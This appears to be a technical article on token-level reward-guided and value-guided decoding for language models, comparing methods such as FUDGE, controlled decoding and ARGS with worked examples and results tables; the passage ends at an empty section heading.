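# Token-level reward-guided and value-guided decoding for language models

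## Text generation, reward models and guided decoding

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a large language model's output during generation without changing the model's weights. At intervals, often at every token, a second model scores the unfinished response, and the decoding procedure (the rule that turns the language model's probabilities into text) favours continuations with high scores. Researchers have used these methods to make text less toxic, to keep it to a topic or verse form, and to bring responses closer to what people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is better known, pursues the same goals by changing the weights.

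### From a prefix to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Its input is a prefix: the prompt together with whatever part of the response already exists. For every token z in the vocabulary the network computes a real number, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

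π_ref(z | prefix) = exp(logit of z) / (sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

The symbol π_ref stands for the frozen base model that guidance will steer. The decoder picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that ends the response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

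A decoding rule chooses the next token from the model's distribution. Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a first short story, the response so far reads "Your story is", and the next token is "boring" with probability 0.60, "short" with 0.30 or "promising" with 0.10. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it continues with "boring". Sampling directly from the distribution yields "promising" one time in ten. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, "boring" and "short" get 0.67 and 0.33, and "promising" cannot appear. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the three original probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As τ approaches zero, temperature sampling becomes greedy decoding.

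Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) survey such rules in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. They note that greedy decoding can fall into repetition, while direct sampling can become incoherent because language models give unlikely tokens too much probability. They borrow an example to show that the most probable text need not be good. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is nothing like a normal run. Top-k and temperature sampling are compromises between greedy decoding and direct sampling. All of these rules use only the base model's probabilities, which reflect what text is common rather than what a reader would want.

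### Reward models, RLHF and best-of-n

A reward model supplies the missing judgment. It maps a prompt x and a complete response y to one number, r(x, y). The training data usually consist of pairs: annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, y_w, and the worse one, y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to the numbers through the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)):

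P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Training then minimizes the average of the negative logarithm of this probability over the preference data:

Loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

A pair with equal scores contributes a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response is two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is two points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction, which adds a linear layer to an existing language model. The layer reads the model's internal representation at the last token and outputs the score. Most practitioners train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

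The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. It also uses only complete responses, so it doesn't determine the score of a partial one. A trained reward model can also misrank complete responses. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained one on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training comparisons made by crowd workers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it ranked 74.58% of the validation pairs correctly.

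Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a model to retrain the language model. Lambert divides it into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model, then optimize the language model against that reward on responses sampled from it. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Because the reward only approximates what people want, unlimited optimization tends to produce text that scores well and reads badly. The standard objective therefore charges the new model π for moving away from the base model, and it measures the distance by the KL divergence:

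KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over responses y of π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that are rare under the base model. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets how much the reward counts against the drift. The maximizer has a closed form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

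This closed form cannot be evaluated directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) approaches the optimum by sampling responses from the current model, scoring them, and adjusting the weights in small, bounded steps towards the responses that did better than expected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It solves the closed form for r and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where Z(x) cancels, so the model can be trained by supervised learning on the preference pairs. Both methods require fine-tuning a copy of the language model, which *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls prohibitively costly for most users.

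Best-of-n is much simpler. It samples K complete responses from the base model (K is the n in the name), scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It requires no training beyond the reward model and no access to logits, and the base model generates every response unaided. Its output distribution also stays close to the base model's. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a known upper bound on the KL divergence between the two, log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.64 for four samples and 1.84 for sixteen. However, best-of-n must generate K responses for each answer, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes the latency and memory use as prohibitive as K grows. Selection also doesn't help when all K responses are poor, a limit that *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) attributes to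 sampling-based methods in general.

### The guidance template

Guided decoding brings the score in earlier, while there is still time to change the response. It needs a prefix scorer s, a model that gives an unfinished response a number. At each step the decoder adds the weighted score of the extended prefix to the base model's log-probability and renormalizes:

log π_λ(z | prefix) = log π_ref(z | prefix) + λ · s(prefix with z added) − log Z(prefix)

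This is the same as multiplying each base probability by exp(λ · s) and rescaling, where λ is the guidance weight, which papers also write as w or β. Rashid and colleagues (2024) state the rule in this form, as do Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. The rule has the same form as the RLHF optimum but applies to a single token, which makes it computable because Z(prefix) is a sum over possible next tokens instead of possible responses. Whether applying the rule token by token reproduces the RLHF optimum depends on what s measures.

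Return to "Your story is", and suppose that a scorer trained to recognize encouraging feedback gives the three extended prefixes 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Next token | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| short | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| promising | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Setting λ = 0 doesn't change the base model's distribution. With λ = 1, the unnormalized weight of "promising" is 0.10 × exp(0.8) = 0.223, and dividing by the sum of the three weights, 1.333, gives a probability of 0.17. With λ = 5, the weight is 0.10 × exp(4) = 5.46 out of a total of 8.67, which gives a probability of 0.63 and makes an initially unlikely word the most likely one. The KL divergence from the base distribution at this step is 0.03 with λ = 1 and 0.93 with λ = 5.

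Adding ten points to all three scores would change none of these probabilities, because normalization cancels any constant the candidates share. The ranking of two candidates depends on how the gap between their scores, multiplied by λ, compares with the gap between their base log-probabilities. Under the template, greedy decoding picks "boring" until λ reaches about 2.3, then "short" until about 2.7, and "promising" above that. Weak guidance can therefore leave a greedy decoder's choice unchanged at a given step, whereas any λ above zero changes the probabilities a sampler draws from. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scorer's scale. Some scorers output values between 0 and 1, while others output log-probabilities or unbounded rewards, so a weight of 5 can have a small effect with one scorer and a very large effect with another.

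### From FUDGE to DeAL

Adjusting token probabilities with an auxiliary model is older than RLHF for chat assistants. Natural-language researchers called it weighted decoding, and early versions performed poorly. A change in what the auxiliary model predicts made the difference for Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*. Their classifier reads a prefix and estimates the probability that the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality. They trained it by cutting labelled texts at every position and giving each prefix the label of the whole. By Bayes' rule,

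P(z | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | prefix with z added) · P(z | prefix)

which is the template with the classifier's log-probability as the score and λ = 1. Yang and Klein noted that one could multiply the score by a constant to strengthen the effect, but declined because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

In one test of FUDGE, GPT-2 Medium had to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets with the right metre, a rhyme and a sentence ending. The unguided model never succeeded, while a fine-tuned version succeeded in 21% of cases and FUDGE in 44%. In one success, the first line ended in "fear", and the guided model wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. A score based only on the text so far would have given no basis for favouring "pretty". The guided lines were less natural by the paper's own measure, as their average perplexity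 (how improbable a text is under a separate language model) rose from 44 to 71.

The next four methods kept the additive rule and varied the scorer. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, replaced the yes-or-no attribute with a graded reward. Mudgal and colleagues (2023), in their work on controlled decoding, derived the additive rule from a KL-regularized objective for each token. Khanov and colleagues applied an ordinary preference reward model to prefixes. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, treated decoding as a search problem and let the model generate further text before scoring, because an objective such as "harmless and within ten words" is hard to judge halfway through a sentence. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) groups the four as methods that steer with explicit rewards.

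| Method | Score of a prefix | Tokens scored at each step | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE (Yang and Klein) | Log-probability that the finished text has the attribute | 200 most probable | Sampling |
| Reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel) | Predicted reward between 0 and 1 | k most probable | Sampling |
| Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues) | Expected final reward if the base model completes the response | Whole vocabulary | Sampling, or the best of K short blocks |
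| ARGS (Khanov and colleagues) | Output of a reward model trained on complete responses | k most probable, mostly 10 | Greedy or sampling |
| DeAL (Huang and colleagues) | Reward after a greedy continuation of up to 32 tokens | 5 or 10 most probable | Greedy in the experiments |

The main motive for guided decoding was to avoid the expense of retraining. Khanov and colleagues described PPO as unstable and expensive, and pointed out that a developer must repeat it whenever the reward changes. Chittepu and colleagues gave the same reason in 2026, noting that separate applications, user populations and safety requirements may each require another run. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that a team can often tune a model with 1 or 7 billion parameters but may be unable to tune one with 70 billion. A small scorer can guide a large model. Deng and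 Raffel steered the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with a scorer built on GPT-2 Small, and put the extra computation at about 3%. They also wanted to avoid additional training because it can worsen a model's performance on other kinds of text.

A separate scorer is also easy to replace. Mudgal and colleagues observed that tuned models are efficient to run but offer little choice of reward after tuning, while an add-on scorer lets the operator change the reward, its weight or a combination of several rewards at inference time. Huang and colleagues also considered privacy, since a company may not want to give the language model's developer a reward model trained on confidential data.

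Guided decoding reduces training but adds computation to every response, and Huang and colleagues concede that their decoding is slower. It also needs the model's next-token probabilities. Yang and Klein presented this as a light requirement in 2021, but Welleck and colleagues reported three years later that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold these probabilities, partly for security. The method therefore suits providers, and people who have a model's weights but cannot afford to tune it, better than it suits outside customers. Best-of-n works through any interface that returns text. When Chittepu and colleagues tested both kinds of method with a reward that combined helpfulness and safety, best-of-n performed best among the methods that did not change the model's weights.

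## What the score of an unfinished response should measure

The guidance template works with any prefix score, but RLHF's target is π_opt, the distribution over complete responses that maximizes its KL-penalized reward. Token-by-token guidance samples from π_opt only if the score is the soft value, which depends on λ and gives extra weight to a prefix's best completions. Some guided decoders use a simpler score, the expected reward if the base model finishes the response without guidance, which can favour different tokens than the soft value does.

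### From complete responses to single tokens

The RLHF objective did not originate with language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which other researchers later adapted to fine-tuning. *EXACT* (2026) derives the objective's closed-form maximizer, π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)) / Z(x), with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a stronger result, which holds for every distribution π over responses:

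E_π[r] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/λ) · log Z(x) − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, so a decoder's shortfall on the RLHF objective is its KL divergence from π_opt, divided by λ. Any prefix score produces some distribution over responses, so this identity gives the exact shortfall from decoding with that score.

A decoder that wants to sample from π_opt one token at a time needs the next-token probabilities of π_opt. Let W(prefix) be the average of exp(λ · r) over the base model's completions of the prefix:

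W(prefix) = E[exp(λ · r(x, y)) | prefix], with the base model completing y

For the bare prompt, W equals Z(x). For a finished response there is nothing left to average, so W equals exp(λ · r). Adding up π_opt over all the responses that begin with a given prefix yields

π_opt(prefix) = π_ref(prefix) · W(prefix) / Z(x)

and dividing this probability for the longer prefix by the one for the shorter prefix yields the rule for the next token z:

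π_opt(z | prefix) = π_ref(z | prefix) · W(prefix with z added) / W(prefix)

The soft value expresses W on the scale of rewards:

V_soft(prefix) = (1/λ) · log W(prefix)

In logarithms, the rule becomes

log π_opt(z | prefix) = log π_ref(z | prefix) + λ · V_soft(prefix with z added) − λ · V_soft(prefix)

This is the guidance template with V_soft as the score, and its normalizer log Z(prefix) equals λ · V_soft(prefix). Any other score that produces π_opt differs from V_soft only by an amount that is the same for all candidates at a step.

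Multiplying the steps together confirms the result. For a response of three tokens, the three correction factors are

W(z₁)/W(x) · W(z₁z₂)/W(z₁) · W(z₁z₂z₃)/W(z₁z₂) = W(z₁z₂z₃)/W(x) = exp(λ · r)/Z(x)

Each step's normalizer cancels the numerator of the step before it, so only the whole-response correction remains. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the same identity as a sum, in which the per-token log-ratios log(π_opt/π_ref) add up to λ · r − log Z(x). It also warns that an arbitrary token scorer need not satisfy it.

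The soft value, V_soft, is the right score because it is also the highest expected reward, minus a KL penalty for remaining departures from the base model, that a steered model can achieve from the prefix onwards. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) builds it backwards from the end of the response, where it equals the reward. One token earlier, it is the most that any next-token distribution can achieve in expected soft value, minus (1/λ) times that distribution's KL divergence from the base model. Solving this maximization gives the logarithm of an average of exponentials, as above. *PITA* (2025) carries the induction back through the whole response. The per-token penalties correspond to the single penalty in the RLHF objective because, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, they add up to a KL divergence over full sequences when there is no discounting.

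The factoring does not require reinforcement learning. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) prove the same result for any target that multiplies the base model's probability by a non-negative function of the finished text. If that function is the probability that the text has some attribute, W(prefix) is the probability that the finished text will have it. FUDGE's classifier estimates this probability, so if its training texts resemble the base model's own completions, its score is a soft value for λ = 1 and a reward equal to the attribute's log-probability. Multiplying FUDGE's score by a constant breaks this equivalence, because the average of a power differs from the power of an average. Such scaling also departs from Bayes' rule, and Yang and Klein chose not to use it.

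### Expected reward and the one-step objective

Mudgal and colleagues chose a different score for controlled decoding, the base model's value function:

V_ref(prefix) = E[r(x, y) | prefix], with the base model completing y

V_soft and V_ref are averages over the same completions. A token's weight under V_soft is the average of the exponentiated rewards, while under V_ref it is the exponential of the average reward. The two weights are equal when all completions earn the same reward and differ greatly when a few earn much more than the rest.

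The argument for V_ref starts from an objective for a single step. Let A(π) be the advantage of a next-token distribution π at some prefix: the average of V_ref after adding a token drawn from π, minus V_ref of the prefix itself. Mudgal and colleagues maximize

J(π) = λ · A(π) − KL(π(· | prefix) ‖ π_ref(· | prefix))

Their Theorem 2.1 says that the unique maximizer is

π(z | prefix) ∝ π_ref(z | prefix) · exp(λ · V_ref(prefix with z added))

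The algebra is the same as for the RLHF optimum, with the next token in place of the response and V_ref in place of the reward. The theorem is correct, but J scores each candidate token by what the base model would write after it. That score would be right if guidance stopped after one token. In practice the decoder keeps steering, and a steered model may reach completions that the base model would usually miss.

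Under Theorem 2.1, the weight of each token z is exp(λ · [V_ref(prefix with z added) − V_ref(prefix)]) divided by a normalizer N(prefix), which is the base model's average of that exponential. Multiplied along a response, the exponentials telescope to exp(λ · [r − V_ref(x)]), as they should. The error comes from the normalizers, which don't cancel. Each is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever the choice of token affects the expected reward. Compared with π_opt, expected-reward guidance therefore takes probability away from responses that pass through prefixes where the next token strongly affects the expected reward. Zhang's general condition is that one-step targets multiply to the whole-response optimum only when the accumulated normalizers are the same for every response. Soft values meet this condition because they make every N equal to 1.

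Mudgal and colleagues call their token-level formulation more restrictive than the sequence-level one behind RLHF and DPO. They also point out that their experiments measure KL divergence over whole responses, which favours PPO, DPO and IPO (a method related to DPO) because those methods directly optimize the trade-off between reward and that divergence.

With exact values, expected-reward guidance never does worse than the unguided base model on the RLHF objective. At any prefix, the base model's own next-token distribution gives J = 0, so the distribution that maximizes J gives at least 0. Averaged over the guided model's responses, the advantages sum to the gain in expected reward and the token penalties sum to the whole-response divergence, so these nonnegative values of J add up to the improvement on the objective.

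### A tree in which the scores disagree

A decoding method can improve on the base model and still be far from optimal. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a tree with two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model makes one more choice, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the base model takes each branch half the time.

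The expected rewards are 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right. With λ = 10, expected-reward guidance gives the branches weights of exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0.5) = 1.65, and it goes left 62% of the time. For the soft value, the weight of the left branch is again 2.72, but the weight of the right branch is

W(right) = 0.05 · exp(10) + 0.95 · exp(0) = 1,102

V_soft is 0.10 on the left and 0.70 on the right, so soft-value guidance goes left about 0.2% of the time. The 0.70 is reasonable because guidance also applies at the second choice, where a weight of 10 makes the 5% token almost certain.

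The mean reward of the finished responses is 0.44 when the expected-reward score guides decoding and 0.997 when the soft value does. The KL divergences from the base model are 1.16 and 3.65. The RLHF objective, which here is the mean reward minus a tenth of the KL divergence, is therefore 0.32 for the expected-reward score and 0.63 for the soft value. Expected-reward guidance thus achieves about half of the maximum. The unguided base model achieves 0.075.

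With λ = 1 the two methods nearly agree. The soft value of the right branch falls to 0.08, and the methods go left 51.2% and 50.4% of the time. At this weight even an optimal decoder can't raise the probability of a 5% token by much, so the base model's expected reward is a good guide to what steering will achieve. The right branch has the higher soft value only once λ exceeds about 1.4.

Stronger guidance makes the expected-reward score perform worse. At λ = 100, expected-reward guidance chooses the left branch 99.3% of the time, and the mean reward drops to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that, in the limit of large λ, it always chooses the left branch and gets a reward of 0.1, while the optimal choice is the right branch, which gives a reward of 1.

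In Theorem 4.2, they add that the inferior choice can require more divergence. If the base model takes the branches with probabilities p_L and p_R, the theorem gives limiting KL divergences of log(1/p_L) for expected-reward guidance and log(1/p_R) for soft-value guidance. These figures count only the first choice. Soft-value guidance must also select the 5% token on the right, which adds log 20, or about 3.0. With equal branch probabilities, its total divergence is 3.7, compared with 0.7 for expected-reward guidance, and the extra divergence yields the extra reward. Expected-reward guidance has both lower reward and higher divergence only if the left branch is less than one-twentieth as probable as the right.

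### Right-or-wrong rewards

The reversal in the tree depends on a safe, intermediate reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the two scores always rank prefixes in the same order. If the base model completes a prefix correctly with probability q, then V_ref = q and W = 1 − q + q · exp(λ), and both increase with q.

The scores still differ in how strongly they favour the better token. If λ = 10 and the base model gives equal probability to two tokens with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, expected-reward guidance favours the better token by a factor of exp(10 × 0.4), about 55, while the optimum favours it by a factor of 1.8. For success rates of 0.02 and 0.001, the factors are 1.2 for expected-reward guidance and 19 for the optimum. Much of the divergence under expected-reward guidance thus comes from choosing between promising prefixes, while a prefix with a slim chance of success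 is only weakly favoured over one with almost none.

Zhou and colleagues used rewards of this kind in their experiments. They steered two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with scorers built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and tested them on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). Each table entry gives the accuracy of a single sampled answer, followed by the KL divergence from the base model.

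| Model and test | Base model | Expected reward | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8%, KL 6.39 | 78.4%, KL 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5%, KL 7.43 | 85.1%, KL 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9%, KL 15.27 | 27.1%, KL 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3%, KL 26.8 | 46.7%, KL 8.69 |

The soft value cut the divergence by half or more in every case, as the calculation for right-or-wrong rewards would suggest. The accuracy gains are small and harder to attribute to the soft value, because its scorer also had a different training loss and a second round of data. On validation problems, replacing that loss with squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, about as much as the accuracy gaps in the table.

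The choice of score made little difference in another of their tests, where a model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. After ordinary pre-training, the model guessed the first step at random. Guidance with either score brought it close to perfect accuracy, while several methods that changed the model's weights failed. Both scores favor the same choices when a task mainly requires distinguishing dead ends from paths that can still reach the goal.

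Repeating the expected-reward approach can also lead to the soft value. In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) first guide the model with the base model's value function. They then train a new value function on the guided model's responses, subtracting the KL cost from the reward, and repeat. Under their Theorem 1, each round improves the policy if the values are exact, and the policy approaches the KL-regularized optimum if the values converge to the optimal ones. In the tree, one repetition is enough. After the first round, the guided model chooses the 5% token in the right branch 99.9% of the time, and its reward there minus the KL cost is 0.70, the soft value. In a longer response, each round guarantees exact soft values only one token further from the end, so a few rounds give an approximation.

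### The reward of the best completion

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, propose a third target, the highest reward that any completion of the prefix can reach:

V_best(prefix) = max over z of V_best(prefix with z added)

Their example against using expected reward resembles the tree. From one prefix, the base model writes a response worth 6 half the time and a response worth −6 the other half. A second prefix always leads to a response worth 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so the base model's value function scores the second prefix higher, even though the best response can't be reached from it. V_best scores the first prefix 6 and the second 4. They prove in Theorem 3 that V_best, if learned exactly, scores every prefix of the best response at least as high as any other prefix.

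The soft value also passes this test. With λ = 1 it rates the uncertain prefix at 5.3, and it prefers that prefix for any λ above about 0.34. The example therefore counts against averaging rewards without exponentiating them. It doesn't support the wider claim by Rashid and colleagues that a value function should be independent of the base model. They argue that guidance exists to improve the base model, so judging prefixes by how that model would complete them makes no sense. But the RLHF objective charges for departures from the base model, which makes a completion that the model rarely writes more expensive to reach. The soft value accounts for this cost. For any reward level c,

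V_soft(prefix) ≥ c − (1/λ) · log(1 / P(r ≥ c | prefix))

where P is the probability that the base model's completion earns at least c. On the right branch of the tree, with c = 1 and λ = 10, the bound is 1 − 3.0/10 = 0.70, which is almost exactly the soft value.

This inequality also relates the three targets. As λ grows, the cost term shrinks and V_soft rises towards V_best. Zhang proves the corresponding limit for KL-regularized values in general. As λ approaches zero, V_soft falls to V_ref. For λ between these extremes, V_soft depends on both the size of the good rewards and their probability.

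| Score | Left branch | Right branch | Goes left, λ = 1 | Goes left, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, V_ref | 0.10 | 0.05 | 51.2% | 62.2% |
| Soft value, V_soft | 0.10 | 0.08 for λ = 1, 0.70 for λ = 10 | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Best completion, V_best | 0.10 | 1.00 | 28.9% | 0.01% |

With λ = 10, the best-completion score is close to optimal. With λ = 1, it sends the decoder to the right 71% of the time, but guidance this weak then finds the reward of 1 only one time in eight. The mean reward is 0.118 and the KL divergence is 0.122, so the RLHF objective is slightly below zero, compared with 0.075 for the unguided base model. V_best therefore lacks the guarantee that V_ref has.

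The limit is further away for real responses than the tree suggests. If a completion is 50 tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of one half, the logarithm of its inverse probability is about 35. With λ = 10, steering to that one completion carries a penalty of 3.5 units of reward, which V_best leaves out. Many similar completions can together be much more probable than any one of them, so the true penalty for reaching a good ending is usually smaller, but rarely zero.

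Rashid and colleagues report better results than controlled decoding. When Llama 3.2 1B summarized 100 Reddit posts, their method reached a mean reward of 2.05, against 1.15 for controlled decoding and 0.98 for the base model. But they also changed the scorer's architecture and training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of using V_best as the target.

### Rare completions and chance events

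The soft value gives heavy weight to rare, high-scoring completions, which makes it optimal in theory but difficult to estimate. Suppose a developer estimates the value of the right branch from ten rollouts. There is a 60% chance that none of them earns the reward of 1, in which case the estimated soft value is 0. With λ = 10, a single success raises that estimate to 0.77, but it raises the estimated expected reward only from 0 to 0.1. Zhang notes that larger values of λ make the exponential average more sensitive to rare high rewards, and proves that the estimate from a finite sample is too low on average.

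This problem is more serious when the base model rarely succeeds. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the soft value of a whole prompt by averaging over base-model responses, mainly with right-or-wrong rewards, and reports that bias and variance stay under control in realistic conditions. Estimating the soft value is not very difficult for a prompt that the model answers correctly a third of the time, but it is for a prefix with one good completion in a thousand, where the soft and expected values also differ most in relative terms.

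Errors in the reward model are a greater concern than sampling noise, because more rollouts don't remove them. If every completion on the left branch deserves 0.1 but the reward model wrongly scores one in a thousand as 1, the expected reward rises only from 0.100 to 0.101. With λ = 10, however, the soft value rises from 0.10 to 0.32, and the optimal policy, once on that branch, generates the overrated completion 89% of the time. This weakness comes from the RLHF objective, which PPO also optimizes. A score that closely matches the optimum will reproduce such mistakes, which is the best argument for using the blunter expected reward when the reward model is unreliable. V_best is the most vulnerable of the three scores, because one overrated completion can determine the score of every prefix that leads to it. Errors in the learned prefix score are a further risk, which grows with the guidance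 weight.

Unlike V_ref and V_best, the soft value also depends on the guidance weight λ, so a scorer trained to predict V_soft directly for one λ has to be retrained for another. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by having the scorer predict the distribution of final rewards under the base model, from which V_soft can be computed for any λ. With right-or-wrong rewards, the single number q describes this distribution.

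Finally, the factoring assumes that the model chooses everything after the prefix. This is true of plain text, where adding a token has only one result, but not of an agent that calls a search engine or runs code. Suppose the 5% chance on the right branch depended on what a search engine returned. The model could not improve that chance by choosing different words, so the branch would be worth 0.05 and the decoder should go left. Averaging exp(λ · r) over complete transcripts would still give 0.70, as if guidance could control what the search engine returned. For this case, Zhang's equations take a plain average of the soft values over the tool's possible outputs and exponentiate only over the model's own choices.

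## Scoring unfinished responses with a reward model trained on complete ones

Estimating the soft value or expected reward of a prefix takes rollouts or extra training. ARGS, a method by Khanov and colleagues, avoids both by scoring the unfinished response as if it were finished, so anyone with an ordinary reward model can start steering decoding immediately. But a reward model trained only on complete responses may not give meaningful scores to incomplete ones.

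### The ARGS procedure

ARGS repeats five steps for every token:

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and the decoder keeps the k most probable tokens.
2. The decoder appends each of these tokens to the prefix, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token.
3. The reward model reads each text and returns a number r, as it would for a finished response.
4. Each token z receives the score log π_ref(z | prefix) + λ · r(prefix with z added).
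5. The decoder takes the token with the highest score, or samples one from the softmax of the scores divided by a temperature τ. It then adds the token to the prefix.

In the story example, suppose the reward model gives the texts ending in "boring", "short" and "promising" rewards of 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0. With λ = 1.5, their scores are −0.51 + 1.5 = 0.99, −1.20 + 2.1 = 0.90 and −2.30 + 4.5 = 2.20. Greedy selection picks "promising", and sampling with τ = 0.7 picks it 75% of the time.

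### Results against ordinary decoding

Khanov and colleagues ran their main experiment on HH-RLHF with the 2023 model LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned it for one pass on the preferred responses, then trained the reward model from the fine-tuned version. Responses could be up to 128 tokens long. They chose λ = 1.5 and k = 10 because these values gave the highest mean reward on validation data.

The table compares ARGS with four ordinary decoding rules. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, and contrastive search penalizes tokens that resemble earlier text. The diversity score falls when short word sequences repeat. The last column gives the share of 300 test prompts on which GPT-4 rated greedy ARGS at least as highly as the other method.

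| Decoding | Mean reward | Diversity | ARGS wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 64.33% |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.783 | 54.33% |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.12 | 0.813 | 55.33% |
| Contrastive search | 5.25 | 0.824 | 62.00% |
| ARGS, greedy | 6.87 | 0.670 | |
| ARGS, sampling | 6.56 | 0.772 | |

Khanov and colleagues report a gain of 19.56% over greedy decoding (the means in the table give 19.9%). A percentage is a poor measure here because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every reward would reduce the same gain to 7%. The difference of 1.14 points is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response 1.14 points ahead has a 76% chance of being preferred, provided the reward model is right.

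The GPT-4 ratings are less favourable to ARGS. Ties count in its favour, so it could score above 50% against an equally good method. ARGS reached only 54.33% against top-k sampling, with a sampling error of about 3 points, which is little evidence of an advantage. It did better against greedy decoding, even though the reward model scored greedy decoding above top-k sampling.

The rewards in the table also come from the same reward model that guided the decoding, so they show that ARGS can raise the score it optimizes, but not that its text is better. For example, when a user asked about winter gloves, greedy decoding produced a reply saying that the question was not understood. ARGS produced a more helpful reply recommending leather gloves, but it went on to include six sentences beginning "They are also very".

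In another experiment, Khanov and colleagues steered two OPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using reward models of 125 or 350 million parameters. They graded all the responses with the larger reward model, so the guiding and grading models differed only when the smaller one guided decoding. ARGS scored higher than greedy decoding with either guide. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data, though, so they may share errors.

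In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) guided LLaMA-7B and Mistral 7B with different reward models, then graded each model's output with the reward model used to guide the other.

| Base model | Decoding | Guiding reward model | Other reward model | GPT-4, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Unguided | 5.80 | 1.58 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-7B | ARGS | 7.85 | 2.94 | 5.82 |
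| Mistral 7B | Unguided | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| Mistral 7B | ARGS | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |

On LLaMA-7B, ARGS improved the responses according to all three graders. On Mistral 7B, the guiding reward model's score rose by 3.8 points while the other reward model's score fell by 4.0. Li and colleagues attribute differences between the reward models to slightly different preferences. A fall this large suggests that some of the gain came from scoring errors specific to the guiding model, although GPT-4 still graded the guided responses higher.

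### Theorem 1 and the all-zero scorer

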